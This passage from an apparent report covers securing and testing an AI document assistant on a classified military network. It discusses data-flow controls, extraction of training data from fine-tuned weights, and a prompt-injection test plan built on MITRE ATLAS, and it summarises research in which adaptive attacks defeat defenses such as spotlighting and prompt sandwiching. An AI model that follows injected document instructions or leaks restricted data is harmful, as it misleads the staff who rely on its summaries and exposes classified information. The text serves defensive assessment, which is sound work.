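Moving the assistant's unclassified model file to the Secret network breaks neither classical rule, but the file could carry malicious code or a backdoor, so the contractor scans and signs it first. Guidance from the NSA and its allies, summarized in TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, similarly advises organizations to quarantine and test outside data before moving it into internal systems, and to use hashes and signatures.

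The transfer can make the hash check fail on the Secret side even when nobody has tampered with the file. Some filters rebuild a file to remove hidden content, which changes its bytes even if the weights keep their values. The office should find out beforehand whether its cross-domain solution rebuilds files. If it does, someone should confirm that the weights are unchanged, then sign the rebuilt version.

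A 140-gigabyte file might also exceed the device's size limit. Staff could split it or get permission to carry it in on a disk. Once a disk has been connected to the Secret server, they should treat it as Secret unless hardware prevented the server from writing to it. Disks are easy to lose or mix up, and Adam lists fewer spills from removable media as one reason to use a cross-domain solution.

The assessor can test the upward route by repeating the changed-byte test through the device, then sending a pickle file and a file with an invalid signature. None of these files should reach the inference server. The cyber test team should also try to send data back. On a one-way link, the contractor's computer shouldn't receive even an acknowledgement, so a person has to tell the contractor that the file arrived.

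### Documents entering the store

Each report has a classification and may also have limits on who can read it, such as US citizens only. The document store splits reports into passages, so it must copy these labels to every passage. If the label is in a heading and the store separates that heading from the paragraphs below it, those paragraphs may end up unlabeled.

To find passages by meaning, the store turns each one into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. It does the same to the question and looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. The access check should happen before the model reads anything:

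1. A clerk logs in, and the user interface looks up her clearance, nationality and unit in an official directory.
2. The store excludes every passage that she isn't allowed to read.
3. It ranks the remaining passages by how closely they match her question.
4. The interface sends the best ones to the model, and marks the answer at the level of the most sensitive one.

Some developers give the model all the passages and instruct it not to reveal the restricted ones. This is unsafe because a cleverly worded question could get around the instruction. It is safer to check permissions after ranking the passages but before the model reads them, though this can still leak some information. If the ten best matches are all restricted, a user gets an empty answer and can infer that restricted reports on the subject exist.

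The assessor can put an invented word into a restricted report and search for it from an account without permission to read the report. The word shouldn't appear in the answer, the list of sources or the suggested questions. The assessor should then grant permission, check that the search finds the word, withdraw permission, and search again. The last search often matters most, because some data stores keep their own copy of the permissions and update it only overnight.

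The embeddings can reveal the text they were made from, though a developer might treat them as unclassified because they look like meaningless numbers. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, compute the embedding of its guess, and correct the guess to bring the two embeddings closer together. After repeated corrections, the model recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly, and it also recovered full names from clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to recover word for word, but a thief might need only the depot and the date. The office should therefore protect embeddings at the same level as the reports and delete them when it deletes the reports.

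### Prompts and answers

A question can be classified even if its answer isn't. For example, the question "Which depots will supply the brigade's move to the coast in March?" reveals the move. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees how agencies handle classified information, issued a notice on AI on March 30, 2026. The notice prohibits staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet or to another environment not accredited for such information (ISOO, 2026). A clerk therefore can't put that question to a public chatbot or to GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified data.

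Data spills are hard to undo. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that once information is in a system, "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean". A single question may be stored in the user's chat history, the logs, the inference server's cache and several backups. The office should list these places before the first spill, because administrators will have to clean all of them.

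ISOO also distinguishes "open" AI systems, which may learn from their users, from "closed" ones, which change only when developers or administrators change them. The assistant's model is closed, so a clerk's question doesn't alter the weights and can't spread through them. But ISOO gives no specific rule for classifying prompts, logs or weights, so agencies have to work out how to classify them from the general rules.

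Before the office sends an answer to an unclassified supplier, someone with release authority has to review it. A paragraph of the assistant's prose takes time to review and is hard to filter. If the supplier only needs part numbers and quantities, the office could have the assistant fill in a fixed form, which is easier to review and filter.

Using commercial models raises the question of who else receives the prompts. On May 1, 2026, during the dispute that led it to replace Claude, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that the agreements cover IL6 and IL7, and that IL7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive information. It was unclear at the time which companies already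 had authorization.

An agreement to put a company's model on a Secret network doesn't determine how the company handles Secret prompts, so the office using the model should get written answers on where the company stores prompts, which of its staff can read them, whether it may train on them, and how it brings in new model versions. Secret prompts must stay on Secret networks even when the company wants examples of bad answers to improve its next model.

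### The Army's block on NIPRGPT

Military services can disagree about a data flow even when it stays at one classification level. The Air Force launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. The Army blocked the tool from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance concerns (Waterman, *Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*, June 2025).

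Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, gave the fullest explanation of the block in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). He called NIPRGPT good for training but said that "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data. He also stressed that staff who use AI must still keep official records and answer public requests for them. Chiulli, the Army technology chief who later signed the NGC2 memo, described the block as part of a move from experiments to a "governance framework" for AI in regular use.

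The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (July 2025) states that the chatbot had an authorization to operate (ATO) at IL5, that independent assessors had checked it, and that a certified red team (a group that imitates attackers) had tested both its infrastructure and its models. According to the FAQ, the system logged and isolated every interaction and used each person's attributes to control access to documents and queries.

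Neither service alleged a leak, and the two accounts are compatible. The Air Force describes its ban on personal information in NIPRGPT as a limit in the terms of use and doesn't mention a filter to enforce it. An official could accept a written rule for an experiment but not for daily work. The Army was also launching its own chatbot service around this time, so it had less to lose from the block.

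The NIPRGPT case shows that one service's authorization to operate (ATO) doesn't oblige another service to allow its own data into the system. The case never led to a public verdict on the evidence. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT in December 2025, after 700,000 people had used it, to make way for GenAI.mil.

### Aggregation and the classification pilot

Sometimes several unclassified facts combine into a classified one. One report might record an order for snow tires, another a charter for two ferries, and a third the cancellation of a battalion's leave. Together they could reveal where the battalion is going and when. The Air Force warned NIPRGPT's users about this risk, which it called "classification by compilation".

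The usual safeguards don't help. The access check passes because the clerk is allowed to read all three reports, and marking the answer at the level of its most sensitive source gives "unclassified". No one can review the combinations in advance either, because a store of 5,000 reports contains about 12.5 million pairs and far more groups of three.

People have always been able to combine facts into something more highly classified than any of them alone, but it took time. An AI assistant can do it in seconds for someone who didn't know what to look for. The risk is most obvious on an unclassified network. On a Secret network, the assistant's answers are already treated as Secret, but Secret facts could still combine into something Top Secret.

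The Department of Defense recommends that cybersecurity staff, data scientists, classification authorities and the data's owners discuss aggregation when they plan an AI system. It also recommends reviewing the system's outputs, at least at every reauthorization, to decide whether the system belongs in a different category. Classification guides, which list what is classified and why, sometimes identify dangerous combinations of facts, such as a unit with its destination and date. To make the review more specific, the assessor could invent a unit, spread those facts across three test reports, and ask the assistant a question that needs all three. If the assistant combines the facts without a warning, the office has to rely on its staff to notice the combination.

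The Pentagon plans to test whether AI can do some of its classification work. In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to begin within six months. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that he blames current procedures for incorrect classifications and for making useful data inaccessible. An earlier notice to industry mentioned high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials make today.

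Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, thinks automation could reduce mislabelling. But he warns that an AI system could make mistakes faster, and that quicker declassification could give an adversary more harmless-looking pieces of information to combine.

Wallin's worries are reasonable. The error rates in Gelbard and Hamilton's experiment don't apply directly to ACME, which is a different system whose models the department hasn't identified. But it is much more serious for a tool to mark an answer too low than too high, because Secret text may then reach the wrong people, whereas an answer marked too high only makes somebody wait for a review. The office could safely let such a tool raise a label automatically, but a person should approve any reduction.

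### Logs

The assistant's logs contain questions and answers, so they need at least as much protection as their most sensitive entry. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) recommends recording who asked what, which model ran, what data it retrieved and which filters applied. This is good advice, but a log that includes the full text of every retrieved passage would become a second document store without the access checks, where an administrator could read a report they aren't allowed to open.

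The office can avoid most of the exposure through its logs by recording each report's number, version and passage location instead of the text. An investigator with permission can then look up the passage. The users' questions in the logs remain sensitive, since a month of questions from the planning staff about one port could reveal an operation that no single report mentions. The tester should log in with a log reader's account and check what is visible.

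Sometimes a security team on a lower network needs alerts from the Secret one. A fixed format works well here too, and the message could contain only a time, a server number and an error code from an approved list. Developers like to add the text that caused an error because it makes faults easier to find, but that text may be a Secret question.

Deleting the logs weekly would reduce the risk, but the records rules Garciga described may forbid it. The office has to set a retention period with its records officer and protect the logs for that long.

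### Fine-tuned weights moving down

Suppose the office trains the assistant's model further on its Secret reports, a process called fine-tuning. The answers improve, but a bug appears, and the contractor asks for a copy of the new weights on the unclassified network so it can investigate the bug.

Fine-tuning alters a model's weights, so a model fine-tuned on Secret text may retain some of it. Connecting a model to a document store leaves the weights unchanged. If the model has only read Secret passages in its input, it can be erased from the server's memory and reloaded from the original file. US intelligence agencies follow a similar distinction, according to *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*.

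*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an experiment on how much such a model keeps. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on emails from the former energy company Enron. They used 14,500 ordinary emails, plus 2,000 that contained a phone number and appeared between one and five times in the training data. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and let it continue. Only an exact match counted:

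| Model | Numbers seen once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1 billion weights) | 34% | 38% | 68% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen (1.5 billion weights) | 45% | 61% | 88% | 90% | 94% |

An attacker could also tell fairly well which numbers were right, because the models were more confident about them. A score based on this confidence had an AUC of about 0.91.

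The attack was easier than a real one because the researchers had the exact text that preceded each number. The Enron emails have also been public for two decades, so the models may already have been trained on some of them. But military reports use standard headings and phrases that an attacker could guess, and the same stock levels may recur across reports.

Larger models can memorize text much longer than a phone number. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that models in the Llama 3 family had memorized large parts of some books, and that one highly memorized book could be rebuilt from a single opening passage. Popular books probably appear many times in web text, so this doesn't mean that a 70-billion-parameter model would memorize a report that appeared once in its training data.

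A model that refuses to repeat its training data may still contain it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data made it output pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Anyone who holds the assistant's weights could try this on their own computer, with no rate limit and no logs. The office could ask its model 500 questions, see no Secret text, and still release weights from which someone else can extract Secret text.

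Cleaning the training data helps only partly. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) notes that attackers can often reconstruct removed names and other details from the surrounding text. Removing duplicate reports should help, given the effect of repetition in the Enron experiment. Another method skips randomly chosen words when adjusting the weights, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat whole passages. This reduces word-for-word copying but gives no mathematical guarantee.

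Even a model that does not repeat its training data may reveal what subject it was trained on. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) made 36 fine-tuned versions of one small model, using 18 datasets in five subjects such as medicine and computer code. Rane gave them neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine, and trained a classifier to guess the subject from the answers. It was right 64 percent of the time for datasets it had never seen, compared with 20 percent by chance. Using only statistics from the weights gave 42 percent, which was too uncertain to count as an established result. Identifying one of five broad subjects is much less specific than finding out that a unit is studying Arctic supply routes, but for some units the subject of the training could itself be classified information.

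Official guidance doesn't say plainly how to classify weights. The Department of Defense's AI guide "does not delve into classification differences", beyond a reference to existing policy for Sensitive Compartmented Information. It does require offices to dispose of weights and test results properly when they retire a system, which implies that both can be sensitive. *Securing Sensitive AI*, by the contractor Everforth ECS, states outright that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. This is a company's opinion, but it matches the practice of marking a product at the level of its most sensitive source, and the extraction experiments support it.

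The logistics office should therefore treat the fine-tuned weights as Secret and refuse to send them down. The assessor can check that the cross-domain solution blocks such transfers by trying to send a harmless safetensors file down through it. The device should reject the file by type, without evaluating its contents. To help the contractor, the office could write a few invented reports that trigger the same bug, have a reviewer clear them for release, and send those instead.

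Keeping a model's weights on the Secret network doesn't protect the classified reports it was trained on from everyone who uses that network. The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, which The Decoder describes as a change from letting models read such data without learning from it. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, points out in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* that a model shared across the department could give people information they aren't cleared to see.

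An assessor can test whether a model reveals its training data by adding a few invented facts to that data, such as a false code for a depot that doesn't exist, and then trying to extract them from the model. If the model produces one, it can probably reveal real facts as well. If it produces none, the assessor may just have asked the wrong questions, so only people with permission to read all the reports in the training data should use the model.

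## What cyber test teams add to the control assessment

In most of the tests described so far, assessors risk asking the wrong questions because they work from a list of required safeguards, which an attacker wouldn't do. A cyber test team starts from what an attacker would want, such as a logistics summary that omits a shortage, and looks for any way to get it.

People use the word "testing" for four different activities:

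| Activity | Question | Access | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control assessment | Is each required safeguard in place, and does it work? | Documents, staff, settings and the running system | A report with a finding for each control |
| Vulnerability scan | Does any part have a known flaw or an unsafe setting? | Usually an administrator's login | A list of matches with severity scores |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker break in, and how far can they get? | An agreed target, often with test accounts and diagrams | Attacks that worked, with the steps and suggested fixes |
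| Red-team exercise | Could an enemy spoil the mission, and would anyone notice? | Whatever a real enemy would have, usually without a warning to the defenders | An account of the attack, the response and the harm |

Suppose a supplier's parts manual contains text written to mislead the assistant, and the office adds the manual to the document store. The assessor confirms that the manual came from an approved supplier. The scanner finds nothing, because the file contains no malware and the PDF library is up to date. A penetration tester who puts a similar manual into a test copy of the store can show that the assistant then leaves out tire shortages. A red team does the same without telling the staff, and learns whether anyone notices before a depot runs out of tires.

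AI developers use "red teaming" more loosely, for almost any attempt to make a model misbehave. It can mean a month of work by specialists or an afternoon of informal testing in a chat window. An authorizing official who reads that a vendor has "red-teamed" its model should ask what testing was done.

### When the tests happen

Developmental testing is meant to find problems while the developers can still fix them. The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on February 25, 2026, requires every part of the department to run cyber tests before every authorization decision, using testers who are independent of the developers. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, applies the requirement to all systems and services, including prototypes that will eventually join a military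 network.

The cyber tests and the control assessment can't replace each other. A program going through the authorization process still has to undergo the tests, and a test team's check of the STIG settings doesn't count as the assessor's work.

Operational testing comes later, with ordinary users in realistic conditions, and its cyber part traditionally has two stages. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers try to find as many weaknesses as they can, working openly with the system's administrators, who give them accounts and diagrams. In an adversarial assessment, a team plays the enemy while the defenders do their normal jobs, and the testers measure the damage to the mission. The cooperative stage gives better coverage, but only the adversarial stage shows whether the defenders would catch an attack.

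The Navy's operational test command still used both terms in its October 2025 handbook (OPTEVFOR (2025)). For developmental testing, the department decided to retire a similar pair of terms and an older six-phase process, according to a Defense Acquisition University (DAU) course description. Developmental testers now repeat a cycle of planning, testing and reporting. They may combine open and hostile methods in one event, which they call purple teaming.

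A system must complete any authorization procedure it needs before its final readiness review for operational testing. The authorizing official therefore normally gives the first approval to run the system before the adversarial assessment, the most realistic of these tests. An AI office assistant might never undergo an adversarial assessment, since operational testing is mainly for larger acquisition programs.

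The contractor could start testing months before the assessment by putting a copy of the assistant and some invented reports on a closed range, an isolated network built for attacks. Tests there require neither an authorization nor a certified military red team.

There is little guidance on AI. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers AI-enabled systems, but it excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it doesn't apply to the document assistant. Testers should still adopt one of its rules, which is to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, because developers who have seen the data can tune a model to pass the test.

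The 2026 manual describes 26 types of cyber test, and none is specifically an attack on a model. The closest is "system misuse and abuse testing", which examines what happens when people use a system in unintended ways. According to slides from July 2025, a separate online appendix on AI-enabled systems was due that August (CSIAC (2025)), but it is unclear whether the department has published it. For now, most test teams probably have to design their own attacks on models.

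### Turning MITRE ATLAS into a test plan

The usual starting point is ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting access or stealing data), and techniques, the ways to achieve them. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in the November 2025 version. A month earlier, ATLAS had 66 techniques. MITRE (2026) has since moved to monthly releases, so a test plan should name the version used.

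Nobody should run all 84 against a document assistant. The team could cut the list down as follows:

1. Draw everything that can put text in front of the model, and write down who controls it. For the assistant, this means the clerks' questions, the reports, the suppliers' manuals, the standing instructions and the chat template.
2. Set aside techniques that need something the assistant lacks. It has no tools, so techniques for misusing tools can wait, but they go back on the list the day someone adds one.
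3. Rank the rest by the harm they could do to logistics and by the evidence that they work. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity label for this. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in realistic exercises, and "realized" ones in actual attacks.
4. Write each remaining technique as a test with a starting position, a number of attempts and a result that two testers would judge the same way.

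The third step needs people who know the mission. A tester might rank the theft of the standing instructions highly because it looks impressive in a screenshot, while a logistics officer would worry far more about a wrong quantity.

The first page of the plan might look like this:

| Technique | Starting position | Test | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A supplier who can send the office a manual | Plant instructions in a test manual, then ask ordinary questions about its subject | The answer follows the planted instructions |
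| Direct prompt injection | A clerk with a normal account | Try to override the rule that every figure needs a source | The assistant gives a figure without one |
| Poisoning the document store | Someone allowed to file reports | File one false report, written to match many likely questions | The false figure appears without the genuine ones that contradict it |
| Data leakage | A clerk with few permissions | Repeat the assessor's invented-word search, using every wording the team can think of | The word appears anywhere |

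The catalogue also includes denial of service, model extraction and backdoors. For these, the team can cite the earlier tests of the inference server and the weights.

A plan like this treats each technique separately, though real attackers combine them. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts without constant supervision. It mapped the agent's weaknesses to ATLAS, diagrammed the order in which an attacker would use them, and looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers depend on. Against the assistant, indirect prompt injection and poisoning both depend on getting a document into the store, so a check on new documents would hinder both. For example, a program could compare the text it extracts from a PDF with the text visible on the page, and hold back any file with hidden passages.

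ATLAS contains only attacks that somebody has already described, so the team should save some of its time, perhaps a quarter, to try attacks that aren't in it.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Markers may separate the parts, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight, but nothing in the software forces it to treat a passage only as information. The model has only a learned tendency to keep commands and data apart, which a database can do by design.

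In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the misleading text into the chat. On the Secret network, the attacker would be a cleared staff member with an account, and would mostly affect answers that only they see. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need an account on the network. They put the text in a document, and an innocent clerk triggers the attack by asking a question that retrieves it.

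This makes the air gap less helpful than it sounds. The office often brings manuals and price lists up from the unclassified network, and a cross-domain solution that filters out executable code will let an English sentence through. The attacker can't receive any data back, but can still cause a summary to omit a shortage. The store's permission check still keeps restricted reports out of the answer.

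### What happened when people tried

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, describes the largest public test of these attacks so far, a competition that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models and competed for $171,800 in prizes. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, simulated tools and rules, and participants tried to make the agent break a particular rule. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts reviewed appeals.

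The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000, or roughly 3.4 percent, succeeded. The researchers report higher success rates because they count sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1 percent. The gap was widest when participants tried to make an agent do something forbidden with its tools, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and indirect ones 36.8 percent. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because participants chose what to attack and how, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

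Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model. The researchers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one try per rule, the models broke between 20 and 60 percent of the rules, depending on the model. After 10 tries, most models had broken nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked, so they would naturally succeed more often than a beginner's.

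The researchers found that attacks often transferred from one model to another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model of the assistant's size, was among the most vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. One template, with only the harmful request changed, got it to break a third of the rules. An attacker could therefore practice on a downloaded model and have no contact with the Secret network until the finished document arrived there. The researchers also found little connection between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, so a more capable base model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

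The contractor could add one of the many published defenses, which often have excellent scores. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defenses with methods adapted to each one. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose search programs not adjusted for the defense, and the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded over 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

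The automated attacks used a program that repeatedly wrote a batch of attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model learned from the scores as it went. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who beat every defense they faced.

A contractor might well try two of the 12 defenses. Spotlighting marks the trusted part of the input and tells the model to concentrate on it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's question after the retrieved text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Success rates were as low as 1 percent with a fixed list of attacks, but above 95 percent against both defenses with the adapted search. The human contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One attack beat sandwiching by presenting the malicious task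 as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user, which repeating the user's question doesn't prevent.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defense could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. A defense that takes an attacker a week to beat may still be worth having, but the office shouldn't rely on it, because a foreign intelligence service can spend a week on an attack.

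Both sets of results are from 2025, and newer models may resist injection better or worse, so the rates shouldn't be used to calculate risk for a 2026 model. The team has to attack the model the office will use, with the office's own standing instructions and documents.

### How little a clean result proves

Suppose the team tries 300 injections against the assistant and none succeeds. If each attempt really had a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the result leaves reasonably possible is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

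(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *p*, the 95 percent upper bound, is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean attempts, the bound is 1 percent.

Even a 1 percent success rate matters because an attacker needs only one success. At that rate, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 300 give a 95 percent chance. Participants in the 2025 competition made about 900 attempts each on average. To reduce the bound on the success rate to 0.1 percent, the team would need 3,000 attempts without a success, which is possible with automation but not by hand.

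The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and testers can easily break that assumption. If the 300 attempts are ten ideas with 30 rewordings each, and the rewordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the team has run closer to ten trials than 300. The upper bound for ten trials is about 26 percent. Repeating the same text is even less useful. With random sampling turned off, the model will normally give the same answer every time.

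The assumption fails completely against an adaptive attacker, who studies each failure and moves toward whatever nearly worked. The bound covers only attacks like the ones the team tried. Spotlighting and sandwiching show how much attack success rates can differ between the two kinds of testing. An office that tried a fixed list of attacks could have recorded a success rate of 1 percent for a defense that a patient opponent would beat almost every time.

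The report to the authorizing official should describe the testers' effort as well as the number of attempts and successes. If two experienced testers spent five days adapting their attacks and found nothing, that is much more reassuring than no success in 300 attempts from a public list, even though it doesn't come with a percentage. A success is easier to interpret, because one working injection proves that the weakness exists. The team can then repeat it with different questions to see how reliable it is.

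### SABER and the medical pilot

The Pentagon's published work on attacking AI has so far given the office little guidance. The research agency DARPA runs a program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which aims to build a model AI red team with its own tools and techniques. DARPA says that researchers have mostly tried attacks such as data poisoning and misleading visual patches in controlled settings, and that the security risks of AI on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". The program's manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, says there is no well-developed way to assess the systems already in use (DARPA).

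SABER's test targets are a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will have to deal with several sensors at once, and will get different amounts of information about its targets to see how much access matters. That comparison could help anyone planning a test, because it would show what a team loses when a vendor won't share details. But as of early December 2026, DARPA appears to have published plans but no test results, and the logistics office won't learn much about its reports from tricks that fool a vehicle's camera.

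A pilot in military medicine tested systems closer to the assistant. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office ran it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared how three language models summarized clinical notes and answered medical questions in a chat (DistilINFO's *Essential DoD GenAI Testing Breakthrough Revealed*). They found over 800 possible vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk, and DefenseScoop (2025) reports that these included biases.

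The 800 findings can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of attempts, and some may be far more serious than others. The choice of testers is more instructive. Most knew medicine, so they could recognize a dangerous summary that a security specialist would have missed. A test of the assistant should likewise include someone who knows how many tires a battalion uses.

Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the office also planned to turn the pilot into reusable test datasets. These would be useful for checking whether an update has made a model worse, but they have the same weakness as any fixed list when used as evidence that a model can withstand an attacker.

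### Should the tests be a condition of connection?

Cyber testing is already compulsory before authorization, but whether it must include attacks on the model is disputed. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommended to the Air Force that testers add attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality to ordinary cyber tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes red-teaming before deployment for the department's AI generally. The reason for such tests is that an assistant can pass every scan and meet every control yet still follow an instruction in a parts manual, a flaw that testers can find only by trying the attack.

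Programs have resisted cyber tests for years. A presentation to the defense industry's trade association lists "excuses" that Pentagon testers collected around 2017 and 2018, including that the authorization process already covers the testing and that arranging a test takes too long (NDIA (2021)). The first claim is wrong under the 2026 manual, but the second is more reasonable than the word "excuse" suggests. Five days of adaptive attacks take much longer to arrange than to carry out, test teams are short of people, and the House proposal for 30-day deployment would leave little time to wait for a team.

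A better objection is that nobody could set a sensible pass mark. If it required that no injection succeed, the 2025 competition suggests that no model of that generation would have passed. If it required a good score on a standard list, contractors would train their models on the list, and scores would improve much faster than security.

This is a good argument against a pass mark, but the department could still require that a competent team has attacked the model, that the authorizing official has seen which attacks worked, and that the system's permissions assume some will work again. Under that rule, the document assistant could probably connect even after a successful injection, as long as staff check quantities and shortages against the original reports. An assistant that can approve transfer orders could not connect until someone removed that permission or required a person to confirm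 each order.

The amount of testing could vary with the change. A fixed set of old attacks, run automatically, is enough for a routine patch to the inference server. Human testers should return when there is a new base model, a new tool or a new outside source of documents, because each gives an attacker something to try that the last team could not test.

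## The shortage of assessors trained in machine learning

In November 2026, the Pentagon was short 24,000 people out of a cyber workforce of about 240,000, according to Mark Gorak, who works on the cyber workforce for the department's chief information officer. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department divides this workforce into 79 roles, up from 76 a year earlier. Each role has its own tasks and a code, which is 612 for the security control assessor.

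Gorak's figure does not measure how many assessors are trained in machine learning. Filling a vacant assessor's post with someone who has never seen a model file reduces the shortage in that figure by one, but it does not help the logistics office get its document assistant examined properly.

The department also loses 10,000 cyber staff each year, according to Gorak's estimate in a DoD workforce bulletin (2025). That is only about 4 percent of the workforce, but the department has to replace all of them before the shortage can shrink. A civilian hiring freeze that began in February 2025 made replacing them harder, though the department created exemptions for cyber posts.

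A count of people with machine-learning skills would have to come from personnel records, which auditors found inadequate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concluded that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI roles but had not made anyone responsible for entering them in its personnel databases. It later promised to code the roles by September 2026 and finish the remaining work by the end of March 2027, and said it needed more money. All three of GAO's recommendations were still open at its September 2025 update.

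A complete count of AI staff would not show how many assessors understand AI, but the department could find out fairly easily. DoD allows each post a primary role code and up to two more, so an assessor's post could also carry an AI role code. The department could then count the posts with both codes and the people qualified for both. Congress may get a figure sooner, because Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires biannual reports on authorizations. According to Carroll, these reports must cover workforce qualifications. They will help only if they list machine learning separately.

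### What the assessor's role requires

The Interagency Federal Cyber Career Pathways Working Group's *Career Pathway Security Control Assessor (612)* (2020) lists 11 core tasks and 41 items of knowledge and skill for the role. The items include firewalls, penetration testing, common software flaws and the security standards for payment cards. None mentions machine learning, although one optional item covers "new and emerging" technologies. The omission isn't surprising, since the list dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. At the time, 72 percent of federal assessors belonged to the government's general information technology occupation and only 4 percent to computer science.

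A certificate is one way to qualify for the role, and approved courses and degrees can also count. The certificates below come from Training Camp, a company that sells exam courses. The middle column shows what DoD expects at each level for one core task, developing methods to measure risk.

| Level | What the assessor can do | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Knows the methods | Security+ |
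| Intermediate | Helps develop them | CISA, CGRC or CISSP |
| Advanced | Develops, reviews or approves them | CISSP, CISA or CISM |

These are general certificates in security, auditing and management. ISACA describes its CISA certificate as tailored to auditors and to people who work in control, assurance and security. That suits much of an assessor's job, but someone could reach the advanced level without ever having trained or tested a model.

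The department has put the AI knowledge in other roles. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* lists security reviews of AI architecture among the core tasks, in wording close to that of one of the assessor's tasks. Such a specialist could help assess the assistant. But when the department published its qualification standards for cybersecurity roles in September 2025, it was still developing those for data and AI roles (DoD, 2025). Without such a standard, an office has to judge for itself whether a specialist is competent.

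### Two tasks that need more than a certificate

One of the assessor's core tasks is to draft statements of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose the contractor submits a backdoor scan of the assistant's model that found nothing. An assessor with good conventional training will check that the scanner was up to date and scanned the right file. She may then treat the result like a clean vulnerability scan and write that the residual risk is low.

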